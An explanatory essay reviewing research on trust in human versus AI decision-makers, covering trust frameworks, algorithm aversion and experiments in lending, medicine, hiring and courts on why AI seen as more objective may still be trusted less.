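# Why people may trust a human decision-maker more than an AI they regard as more objective

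## Trust, objectivity and how studies compare a human with an AI

Two people with the same income, debts and payment record apply to a bank for the same loan. The bank refuses both in letters that give the same reasons in the same words. A loan officer signed one letter, and the other ends with a note that an AI made the decision.

Many people describe an AI as more objective than a human decision-maker, since it has no friends to favour and no bad moods. Yet many also trust the human's decision more, sometimes even when the two decisions are identical. This seems odd because objectivity sounds like a reason for trust. Researchers have looked for this gap in trust in lending, medicine, courts, hiring and public services, and they disagree about how large it is, what causes it, and whether it lasts once people have their own money at stake.

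Part of the disagreement is about what words mean, including "AI". In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) use the term for any machine or system that relies on an algorithm or statistical model to do work that usually needs human intelligence. This definition covers both chatbots and scoring formulas that a clerk could work out on paper, and researchers have run trust experiments on both.

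### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most psychologists who study trust in AI take their framework from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about people at work. It defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control the other party. Vulnerability is the important part of this definition, because someone with nothing to lose doesn't need to trust.

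Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the trusted party that earn trust. Reliance is acting on that trust, such as by following advice or handing over a decision. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from the act of relying on someone, because only the act carries risk. In their model, a person compares their trust with the risk of the situation and relies on the other party only if the trust is greater. Someone with moderate trust in an AI might therefore let it choose a film but not a mortgage, while trusting it equally in both cases.

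Reliance can also occur without trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague nobody would trust, because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, loan applicants submit to whichever decision-maker the bank has chosen, so researchers can infer almost nothing from this about whether the applicants trust it.

Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness. A system can be safe and reliable while people think it is neither, and the reverse also happens. An experiment that changes only the signature on a letter can measure only perceived trustworthiness. Their review also shows that one common scale combines statements such as "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single measure. Two studies may therefore both report a drop in "trust" when one measured doubts about competence and the other measured doubts about character.

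Some philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because genuine trust needs a party capable of good will or of honouring a commitment. They may be right about what trust ought to mean, but whether people in fact treat AI as something they can trust is a separate question. Everett and colleagues cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The 1995 definition can accommodate this, since it requires only that the person trusting perceive the other party as acting with volition.

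### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with its accounts but not with its customers. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person trusting, aside from any profit motive, and it implies some personal attachment, like that of a mentor to a protégé. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. A lender may faithfully follow the principle of pursuing profit at all costs, but borrowers who reject that principle will not credit the lender with integrity.

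In this scheme, most of objectivity falls under integrity, where Mayer and colleagues place fairness and consistency. They warn that consistency alone is not enough, since a person can be consistently selfish. Objectivity also falls partly under ability, because a decision-maker who ignores irrelevant things may make fewer mistakes. It has no bearing on benevolence, because a decision-maker can judge every file by the same facts without caring what happens to the applicants.

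One case in the 1995 paper is similar to the loan puzzle. A possible mentor is highly able and known for integrity but has no particular attachment to a junior employee. The employee might not confide a mistake, because the mentor might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. This makes the loan puzzle seem less odd, since people can likewise think the bank's AI is fair and competent and still doubt that it is on their side.

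The same model also poses a problem for this explanation. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before anyone has evidence of the other's goodwill, and that benevolence matters more later. A loan applicant may deal with the officer only once, so an AI's reputation for fairness should count heavily in its favour. If people still prefer the officer, they may assume that any human has a little goodwill, or they may think integrity requires more than even-handedness. We can't tell which from the model alone, and it was developed to describe trust in people rather than machines.

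### What "objective" can mean

Someone who calls the bank's AI objective could have at least three things in mind.

Objectivity can mean impartiality, which is favouring nobody and holding no prejudice against anybody. It can also mean consistency, so that the same file gets the same answer on any day, or freedom from emotion. People often associate these qualities with one another, but a decision-maker can easily have some without the others. A formula that always deducts points for a foreign surname is consistent and free from emotion, but it is not impartial. An officer with no favourites may be stricter before lunch than after it. Another may feel sorry for every applicant and still treat them all alike.

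Accuracy is how often the decision-maker is right, in this case about who will repay, and it is separate from being impartial, consistent and unemotional. A bank that approved every application would have all three of those qualities but would not separate good risks from bad. Conversely, an officer who turns away everyone from a poor district out of prejudice might predict defaults better than chance.

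A formula can give consistent predictions even when much of what goes into it is impressionistic. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the use of a formula "objective" and stress its consistency: it yields precisely reproducible predictions. One formula they discuss, from 1941, forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings. Some were fairly factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were impressionistic, such as a psychiatrist's reading of whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The formula was still more accurate than the hospital's psychiatrists, correctly forecasting 90% of the full remissions compared with their 52%.

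Perceived objectivity is the belief that a decision-maker relies on facts and rules rather than feeling, favour or prejudice. People can hold this belief about a system that is heavily biased.

Researchers also call a task objective when an outside standard shows who was right. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, give investment decisions and sports predictions as examples, and contrast them with matters of personal taste. An impartial loan officer may have to predict whether a borrower will repay, which is an objective task, and also decide whether the borrower deserves a second chance, which is not. A finding that people accept AI for objective tasks therefore does not show that they regard the AI itself as objective, or that they would trust it more if they did.

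### From clinical prediction to "algorithm aversion"

This research grew out of a dispute about accuracy. Grove and Meehl trace the first comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour or against him. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a good share of the cases undecided.

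In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts with statistical methods. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that even simple linear models beat experts at tasks like clinical diagnosis. A larger review by Grove and Meehl covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour: 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even, and 8 favoured the human, who in most of the studies had seen more information than the formula used. Despite this evidence, many professionals kept using their own judgment.

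For decades the evidence that people distrusted formulas was mostly anecdotal. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. They found that this tendency was strongest after people had watched the algorithm make mistakes. Later researchers used the term much more broadly. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen definitions from the literature and sorted them into two groups. The strict definitions apply only when someone turns down an algorithm they can see is better, while the loose ones include any general dislike of algorithms.

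In the example of the two letters, nobody told the applicants whether the officer or the AI judges loans better. An applicant who prefers the officer is therefore averse to the AI only in the loose sense, and may not be making a mistake.

The age of some studies is another problem. Experiments a decade ago used systems very unlike the chatbots people now talk to every day, and Everett and colleagues warn that findings about trust in AI may become outdated.

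### How researchers run the comparison

The two letters amount to a vignette experiment, in which participants read a short description of a case and the researcher randomly varies one detail, here the identity of the decision-maker. Each person usually reads only one version, which makes it harder to guess what the study is about. Because chance alone determined who read which letter, a reliable difference between the groups' average ratings must come from the signature. Researchers often also ask about an intermediate belief, such as how objective the decision-maker seemed. They then use a mediation analysis to test whether the signature affects trust by changing that belief. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers did not assign the belief at random.

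Vignettes are cheap to run, and they let researchers study decisions that would be unethical to impose on real people. Their weakness is that participants only imagine the situation, so nobody actually loses a loan or has to act on the rating they give.

In an incentivised choice, participants pick the human or the AI, and their pay depends on the outcome. Filiz and colleagues gave such a choice to 143 students at a German university. Each student had to entrust a service to either an algorithm or human experts, knowing that the algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. A draw from a pack of ten cards decided the outcome, and success paid €4. Choosing the algorithm was therefore worth €2.80 on average and choosing the experts €2.40, but 56 students (39%) chose the experts.

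Everyone faced the same odds, but the service described to them differed. When the service was driving, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files, 49% chose the humans, compared with 29% when it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, but the sample was small and indulging a preference cost only forty cents. The study design may matter too. Filiz and colleagues describe an earlier vignette study, in which someone could wrongly lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm's error, that found no effect of how serious the consequences were.

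A choice between two options records which one a person prefers but not how strongly. For advice about numbers, researchers have a finer measure. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

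Suppose someone first guesses 100, reads advice of 140, and settles on 110. They have moved 10 of the 40 points between their guess and the advice, so the weight they gave the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. The weight is negative if someone moves away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it; Logg and colleagues reset such values to 0 and 1, respectively. If the first guess equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

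People underuse almost everyone's advice, so a weight as low as 0.25 does not necessarily show distrust of the adviser. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. According to Logg and colleagues, people who get advice from one randomly chosen person would generally do best to give it a weight of 0.5, but on average they give it only 0.30 to 0.35. Researchers who compare an AI with the participant's own judgment can therefore mistake ordinary overconfidence for a dislike of machines.

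Researchers can isolate the effect of the source by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues had people guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both labels were true, because the algorithm averaged those participants' guesses. People relied on the estimate more under the algorithm label, an effect that Logg and colleagues called algorithm appreciation.

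## Evidence that AI is seen as more objective but less trustworthy

When researchers ask in general terms whether a human or a computer would decide more fairly, more people choose the computer. In *Who is the fairest of them all?* (2020), Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese put this question to a representative sample of 958 adults in the Netherlands. Of these, 38% chose AI and 23% chose humans. Another 9% said it depended, both were equally fair, or the two should work together, and 30% gave no clear answer.

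Respondents were choosing which was fairer, not which was more objective, but many of the reasons they gave in their own words concerned objectivity. Emotion came up in a quarter of the answers. Among the 585 people who clearly picked a side, 22% called AI fairer because it has no feelings, while 9% called humans fairer because they do. Some wrote that a computer works from facts. Others thought it harder to manipulate, including one who expected that, once programmed, "the computer will be absurdly fair". A few pointed out that people write the programs, which some saw as a reason for doubt and others found reassuring. Younger and better-educated respondents were more likely to choose AI.

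The survey's wording may have slightly influenced people's answers. Before answering, they read a definition of AI decisions as ones that computers make automatically "based on data", which is close to one of the reasons they later gave. The survey also predates today's chatbots.

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports similar findings from two short surveys and a game run by researchers at University College Dublin. In one survey, 100 people rated how either an AI or a typical person makes decisions, on a scale from 1 ("feeling") to 9 ("reason"). The average rating was 8.35 for the AI and 4.33 for the typical person, slightly on the feeling side of the midpoint.

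That scale forces a choice between reason and feeling, although a decision-maker can use both. In the other survey, 101 people rated the AI and the typical person on reason and on feeling separately. The researchers subtracted each reason rating from the feeling rating, giving scores from −8 (all reason) to +8 (all feeling). The AI scored −5.78 and the typical person +1.68. Participants evidently saw AI as almost purely rational, and humans as using both reason and feeling but leaning towards feeling.

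### The same unfair offer from an AI and a human

Both surveys asked about AI and people in general, so participants may have imagined different decisions for AI than for people. The game avoided this problem by having everyone react to the same decision.

It was an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers they find unfair. The Dublin researchers recruited 630 people and told some that the other player was another participant and the rest that it was a recently developed AI. Every participant then received the same offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, with the other 90 going to the proposer. The money was real, and a noticeable bonus for such a short task.

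When the offer came from an AI, 49.2% accepted it, compared with 37.5% when it came from a human. Participants also rated the AI's decision as driven more by reason and the human's as driven more by feeling, although the two decisions were identical. The difference was much smaller than in the survey, with scores of −1.27 for the AI and +1.48 for the human. The questions differed somewhat, and people in the game rated only one player each, so they could not compare the two. Those who rated the AI had also just received a stingy offer from it.

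The higher acceptance rate is not evidence of higher trust, because a person who accepts 10 cents already knows what they will get and is not relying on anything the AI might do later. They may take less offence at an AI than at a human. The researchers acknowledge that people may expect less moral behaviour from an AI, or may not expect it to follow norms of fairness. About half of the participants still gave up their 10 cents rather than let the AI keep 90.

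The researchers also suggest that the same belief could reduce trust in other situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Someone who sees an AI as a rational maximiser might expect it to betray them. The researchers did not test this, but it shows that a decision-maker can be rational without being impartial, as when an AI keeps 90 cents of every dollar for itself.

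### Lower trust in identical loan assessments

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) offers one of the cleanest comparisons of trust in human and algorithmic judgments. The researchers showed 179 American online workers profiles of loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. Half of the workers read that the predictions came from a credit analyst, and half that they came from a statistical model. The profiles came from a real German credit dataset and listed details such as loan size, employment and credit history.

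Participants first guessed whether the prediction was right, and the best guessers earned a bonus. They then learned whether the applicant had repaid, and rated how fair and understandable the prediction was, and how willing they would be to trust the analyst or model to decide on loans in real life. They did this for ten applicants, five men and five women. Eight of the ten had repaid, and the prediction was wrong about four of those eight.

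The researchers also varied whom the errors affected. In the unbiased version, the predictor wrongly marked two men and two women as likely to default. In the biased version, it wrongly marked four women and no men, so it rejected every woman who had repaid.

Participants rated the model lower than the analyst on every question at the end of the experiment. The researchers report these gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary from person to person; by a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The model scored 0.27 lower on accuracy, 0.33 lower on fairness and 0.41 lower on how well people understood it. The largest gap, 0.53, was on whether the participant's own bank should use it to approve and reject loans. The model scored lower on understanding even though both groups saw the same profiles and outcomes and neither was told how the predictions were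 made.

Before participants saw the first error, their ratings of the analyst and the model did not differ significantly. Both ratings then fell, but the model's fell further, and trust in it to make real decisions was 0.35 standard deviations lower than trust in the analyst. The label alone may therefore do little to reduce trust in this setting until people see an error. However, participants had seen only about two predictions each before the first error, and a study of this size could have missed a small difference.

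Bias seemed to hurt the model's ratings more than the analyst's. After the first error, the model's ratings dropped significantly further than the analyst's on every question in the biased version, but the difference was not significant in the unbiased version. By the end, participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model.

Participants' written comments fit this pattern. Of the comments the researchers could classify, 25% of those about the analyst included praise, compared with 6% of those about the model. Two people who had watched the analyst reject every creditworthy woman still described the analyst as fair. Comments about the model mentioned unfairness more often, and one participant called it "pretty sexist". However, people complained of poor performance more often when they wrote about the analyst.

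Mok and colleagues speculate that people expect some bias from humans and hold machines to a higher standard. If so, a reputation for objectivity could hurt an AI that makes a biased mistake, because people would have expected it to be less biased than a human. The experiment can't confirm this because the researchers did not ask participants what they had expected. The evidence on bias is also weaker than the evidence for the overall gap. Splitting the sample by both label and bias left about 45 people in each group, and the gaps after unbiased errors reached 0.35, so the study could easily have missed a real difference after those errors.

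The results also complicate the claim that people see AI as more objective. The Dutch respondents, who were thinking about AI in general, more often called it fairer, but the American participants, who had watched a particular model make mistakes, called it less fair than a human who made the same ones. People may abandon their general beliefs about AI once they see a system make mistakes.

### Trust without any record of performance

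In many real situations, people have no record of past decisions to judge by. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, tested this kind of case with 2,100 people in Hungary. Participants read about hypothetical decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. The study randomly varied whether the decisions involved a human or relied on an AI.

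Participants trusted the decisions more when a human was involved, except in financial investment. The drop in trust in AI was smaller among participants who understood AI well, had few worries about privacy or had an open personality. The experiment is more than ten times the size of the American one, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Its weakness is that participants had no information on how well either option performed, so those who trusted the human more may simply have assumed that the human would be right more often.

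The two findings seem to conflict, because the Hungarians trusted AI less without having seen it make a mistake, whereas the Americans did so only after its first error. The kind of decision may explain the difference. Predicting whether a borrower will repay is a financial question with a checkable answer, and the Hungarians trusted humans no more than AI in finance. However, investing and lending are different tasks, and the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right.

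In medicine, people can strongly prefer a doctor working without AI, even when the alternatives keep a doctor in charge. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports a survey in which 524 people chose the arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, 26.7% chose a doctor who used AI for a second opinion, and 7.8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor reviewed. None of the options left the AI to decide alone. The answers show which arrangement people preferred, not how much they trusted each one, so some of those who chose the doctor alone may also have trusted the AI a good deal.

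### Do the same people hold both beliefs?

So far the evidence for perceived objectivity and the evidence for lower trust come from different groups of people. This is a weakness, because the people who see AI as more objective may not be the ones who trust it less. For example, if 40% of a population thought AI was more objective and trusted it more than humans, while the other 60% thought it less objective and trusted it less, one survey could find that many people see AI as more objective and another that most people trust humans more, even though no one held both beliefs.

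None of the studies described above asked the same people how objective a decision-maker was and how much they trusted it. Helberger and colleagues asked about fairness and the Dublin researchers asked about reason and feeling, but neither measured trust. Orbán and Stefkovics measured trust but not perceived objectivity. The American loan experiment measured both fairness and trust, and the model did worse on both.

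Another loan experiment addresses the question more directly. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (2021), Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl described loan applicants a lender had rejected, and told participants that either a human or an automated system had made the decision. The decisions came from a statistical model that the researchers had trained on a public dataset of home loan decisions.

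Everyone received the same detailed explanation, which listed the facts about the applicant in order of importance, with credit history at the top and gender at the bottom. It also described three changes that would each have led to approval, such as a co-applicant income of at least $800 a month. Participants then rated the decision-maker's trustworthiness and "informational fairness", meaning whether the applicant had received adequate information and explanation.

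The researchers expected participants to rate the human higher on both informational fairness and trust. Instead, the 196 participants rated the automated system higher on informational fairness, by 3.68 to 3.47 on a five-point scale, and trust did not differ significantly. People who knew more about AI preferred the system more strongly. The participants were 26 years old on average and 42% were students, so they may have been unusually comfortable with AI.

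Participants in this experiment therefore rated the AI higher on informational fairness but did not clearly trust it more, though the experiment did not find that they trusted it less. Informational fairness is also a narrow measure, since an officer could thoroughly explain a prejudiced decision. Schoeffer and colleagues suspect from participants' comments that the AI scored higher because people thought it was free from emotion and subjectivity. That would bring the result closer to perceived objectivity, but their rating scale did not measure this directly.

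The best evidence that one person can hold both beliefs comes from the written answers in the Dutch survey. One respondent wrote that AI might be "more objective, but that is not everything", and that a human must make the final judgement. Another described the computer as unbiased, efficient and accurate, but insisted that people should make important decisions. A third wanted a human involved in some decisions "because objectivity alone is not enough". Few respondents gave such answers. About 4% mentioned the need for a human touch, and about 1% rejected automated decisions on principle. But nobody had asked them about trust or who should decide, so we can't tell from these figures how many would have agreed.

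A direct test would be easy to run, but the order of the questions could affect the answers. *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, from the University of Exeter, reports that people judged human decision-makers more harshly after a prompt to think about AI decisions. Someone who rates an AI first may then mark the human down for being moody or biased, making the AI's advantage in objectivity look larger. Researchers can avoid this by having each participant rate only one decision-maker, on both objectivity and trust.

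### How objectivity can add to trust while total trust falls

People can see an AI as more objective than a human and still trust it less without contradicting themselves, because their other beliefs about the AI may reduce their trust by more than its perceived objectivity increases it.

An example with invented numbers makes this easier to see. Imagine that people rate the loan officer and the bank's AI on seven-point scales. The officer averages 4.0 for objectivity and 5.0 for trust. Labelling the same decision as the AI's raises perceived objectivity by 0.8, to 4.8, and each extra point of perceived objectivity adds 0.5 points of trust. Through objectivity, the AI label therefore adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points of trust. Suppose that everything else the label brings to mind, such as a lack of compassion or nobody to complain to, takes away 0.9. Then:

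total change in trust = (0.8 × 0.5) − 0.9 = −0.5

The AI's final trust rating is 4.5, half a point below the officer's. Being seen as more objective still raises its rating, which would otherwise be 4.1. Statisticians call this inconsistent mediation, where the effect through one intermediate belief runs in the opposite direction to the total effect.

If the other beliefs lowered trust by only 0.4, they would cancel out the effect of perceived objectivity, and a researcher who measured only trust would conclude that the label made no difference. If they lowered it by 0.2, people would trust the AI more than the officer. This could explain the Hungarian result for financial investment, if people value objectivity more, or compassion less, when money is at stake. Another possible explanation is that people think AI is better at investing.

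In the study by Schoeffer and colleagues, the system's advantage in perceived fairness may have been too small to produce a significant difference in trust, even if nothing else lowered trust. Participants who rated fairness higher also tended to rate trust higher, with a correlation of 0.69. If that relationship were entirely causal, a rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that the system's 0.21-point advantage in fairness would add about 0.17 points of trust. A difference that small could easily fail to reach significance with 196 participants.

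### What mediation analysis can prove

Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate the numbers in such a sum. Random assignment gives them solid evidence for two of these numbers, how much the AI label changes trust overall and how much it changes perceived objectivity. If the label had no effect on perceived objectivity, they would have good reason to doubt that it changes trust by that route.

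The link from perceived objectivity to trust has no such support. Someone who likes technology may rate an AI as both objective and trustworthy without either opinion causing the other. Trust may also lead people to see an AI as objective, much as they credit their friends with good judgement.

The mediation analysis in the ultimatum game study fits the idea that people accepted the AI's offer because they thought the AI was rational. But participants described the other player's reasoning after they had accepted or rejected the offer, so they may have been justifying their choice. The researchers recognise this and propose measuring the belief first and playing the game a few days later. That would rule out after-the-fact justification, although people who see AI as rational might still differ in other ways from those who don't.

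An error in the estimated effect of perceived objectivity on trust also distorts the estimate of all the other effects combined. Suppose that in the loan example an extra point of perceived objectivity adds only 0.2 points of trust instead of 0.5. The benefit from objectivity shrinks from 0.4 to 0.16. Since the total is still −0.5, the other effects must add up to −0.66 rather than −0.9. Researchers get this combined figure by subtraction, so they can't use it to determine whether people missed compassion, doubted the AI's accuracy or wanted someone to hold responsible. To separate these, they have to measure each belief, and the same uncertainty about cause and effect applies to each one.

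The sum also assumes that objectivity raises trust in an AI as much as in a human. People may take objectivity for granted in an AI but value it highly in a loan officer because they don't expect it. Researchers could test this by varying objectivity as well as the label, for example by telling a random half of each group that an outside audit had found no favouritism in the decision-maker's past loans. If the audit raised trust in the officer but not in the AI, perceived objectivity would add less to trust in the AI than a standard mediation analysis suggests. The audit would have to cover only favouritism, because news that the past decisions were also accurate would raise trust for a different reason.

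## Objectivity understood as ignoring the individual case

An AI's perceived objectivity can give people a reason to distrust it. Suppose two loan applicants have the same payment record, with four missed payments each last year. One was careless and the other was in hospital. The applicant who was in hospital assumes the bank's AI counts missed payments the same way for everyone, whatever the reason. A loan officer might have asked why the payments were missed. The AI's consistency gives this applicant a reason to distrust it, because they don't want to be treated like everyone else who missed four payments.

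To distrust the AI for its consistency, the applicant has to believe that it follows a fixed rule, that the rule leaves out the illness, and that the illness should change the answer. Anyone who rejects one of these beliefs can find the AI both consistent and trustworthy. The complaint is about consistency rather than impartiality, since the applicant isn't accusing the AI of favouring anybody.

This complicates the earlier sum, in which perceived objectivity could only add to trust. When people are told that the decision-maker is an AI, they may assume both that it won't play favourites and that it won't make exceptions. If so, a single question about how objective the AI seemed measures two beliefs together, one that raises trust and one that may lower it.

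Researchers have studied three versions of the worry. Patients may think an AI overlooks what is unusual about them, employees may think it uses the wrong kind of information, and consumers may think it cannot do some tasks at all.

### Uniqueness neglect in medicine

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) uses the term "uniqueness neglect" for the concern that an AI is less able than a human to account for a patient's unique characteristics and circumstances. In experiments with real and hypothetical choices, people were less likely to use healthcare when the provider was automated rather than human, and they would pay less for it. Differences in how well providers performed also mattered less to them when the provider was automated.

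Longoni and colleagues found more resistance to medical AI among people who saw themselves as more unique, and a mediation analysis also linked resistance to uniqueness, but both results are correlational. Their later experiments are more persuasive because they changed the situation. Resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants considered care for someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. A doctor in charge could reassure people for many reasons, but the result about other patients is harder to explain without uniqueness. If participants had just thought AI was bad at medicine, they should have resisted it on a stranger's behalf too, unless they cared less about getting a stranger's treatment right.

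Participants apparently thought that a standard procedure would suit other people but not them. Most of them must have been wrong, because a procedure that failed most patients would have a poor record. Every patient is unique in some way, but a standard procedure fails only those whose unusual features change the correct treatment.

The resistance also has limits. Critics pointed out that participants preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the doctor. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. In their view, people weigh their dislike of it against other things, such as cost and performance.

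### Reducing employees to numbers

People have a related complaint about the use of algorithms in personnel decisions. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, argue that people expect an algorithm to turn an employee's qualities into numbers or leave them out, and so to miss how those qualities fit together. They tested this in five experiments that measured perceived fairness rather than trust.

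In one study, 199 online workers read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen the workers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fairness of the managers' decisions at 4.92 and the algorithm's at 4.21. They thought both had given about the same consideration to measurable things such as hours worked, but they rated consideration of qualities such as leadership and attitude at 5.43 for the managers and 4.53 for the algorithm. Yet they guessed that the algorithm had taken more factors into account overall, about 7.5 compared with 6. Participants evidently thought the algorithm used many facts about each worker but too few of the relevant ones.

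An employer might try to solve this by announcing that its algorithm does consider such qualities. Newman and colleagues tested the idea on 1,654 employees of a private university, who knew that changes to personnel practices were coming. The employees read about a process for deciding pay, promotions and layoffs, run by either a human resources team or an algorithm. The process emphasised either leadership, attitude and potential or profitability, hours and completed projects. Employees thought it was fairer when it used the softer qualities, but they rated the algorithm below the team whichever list they read. The gap was only 0.17 points, or 0.11 standard deviations, much smaller than the gap among online workers.

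People may suspect an algorithm of ignoring their individual case even when they can explain themselves. In another experiment, 197 students read about a performance review in which employees recorded a video about the year's difficulties and achievements. The manager and the algorithm received the same data and video. Students still rated the algorithm higher than the manager (4.80 versus 4.03) on questions such as whether the review would "just reduce me to a number".

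The last experiment came closer to a real decision. Newman and colleagues told 213 students that they were about to record a job interview and that the best performers would be shortlisted for future opportunities. Students who knew little about the scoring rated a human evaluator and an algorithm about equally fair, which suggests that people don't give an evaluator credit merely for being human. Describing the criteria, which included past accomplishments and tone of voice, raised the human's rating but not the algorithm's. Newman and colleagues conclude that people doubt an algorithm can use the right information even when it has it.

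This complaint is broader than uniqueness neglect. The online workers were judging decisions about strangers and still thought the algorithm was less fair, whereas the resistance to medical AI disappeared when the patient was someone else. The comparison is loose because one set of experiments measured perceived fairness and the other measured willingness to use a service. But it suggests that people can object to how an algorithm treats anyone, without thinking of themselves as an exception.

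### Tasks that seem to need intuition

People can also doubt an AI when nobody's individuality is at stake. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, distinguish objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective ones, which people think depend on opinion or intuition. They report four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

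One field study ran Facebook advertisements offering advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's advertisement and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, not a significant difference. A click is real behaviour, but it requires no commitment and may reflect curiosity more than trust.

Dating and finance differ in many ways, so a better test keeps the task the same and changes only its description. Castelo and colleagues asked people to predict a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, while others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The difference disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms can create art and music and understand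 emotions. A stock index has no personal history for an algorithm to neglect, so uniqueness neglect can't explain this result. Participants seem to have doubted that the algorithm had the right abilities.

Describing a task as more objective also increased interest in an algorithm's advice in the field. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes two advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One only offered the advice, while the other added that "using objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date". More people clicked on the second. This shows that a sentence of marketing can change which abilities people think a task requires, not that dating is an objective task or that the algorithm gave good advice.

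A similar change can affect judgements about people, such as whom a university should admit. *How information processing style shapes people's algorithm adoption* proposes that people expect algorithms to be good with general propositions and human experts with the details of a case. When the experiments made general propositions seem more important, participants were less averse to relying on an algorithm. This supports the idea that people object to a general rule because they think the details matter more.

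More recent work raises doubts about how far distrust of AI in subjective tasks extends. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. People may have become more accepting of AI since 2019, but the task was also different. Participants could read the answers, so they had less need to guess what an algorithm could do, and the questions were about economics rather than their own lives.

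### Human and algorithmic judges in a divorce

Courts aim to treat like cases alike, but they also have to consider what is particular to each one. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) asked people to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce. In the simple version, the couple shared their costs and property equally. A second version added technical complications such as a mortgage and an inheritance, and a third added emotional ones such as the partner's mental health problems. Participants then read that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated AI would decide the case. The AI would apply the legislation and relevant case law.

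Participants rated how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge was, each on a nine-point scale, and the average was the measure of trust. Among the 608 Americans in the first experiment, the human judge scored 6.64 and the algorithmic judge 5.71. Trust in the algorithm was even lower when the case was emotionally complex, but technical complications did not significantly change it. Participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper, but they were less willing to submit the case to the court when the judge was an algorithm (5.61 out of 11) than when the judge was human (8.39).

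A second experiment, with 1,214 people, found almost the same gap in trust, 6.58 to 5.65. Emotional complications again lowered trust in the algorithm, and technical ones again did not. This time, however, both kinds also lowered trust in the human judge. When Yalcin and colleagues pooled these experiments with a third, for a total of 3,039 participants, they still found that emotional complexity especially reduced trust in the algorithm.

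A couple's mortgage and inheritance are as particular to them as an illness, so if people thought an AI ignored everything particular, technical complications should have lowered their trust too. Instead, they seem to think a machine can handle complicated property but not a partner's breakdown. This resembles the belief that a personnel algorithm considers many factors but few qualities of character. The results also fit the simpler explanation that people want a judge with empathy, and the experiments did not measure either belief directly.

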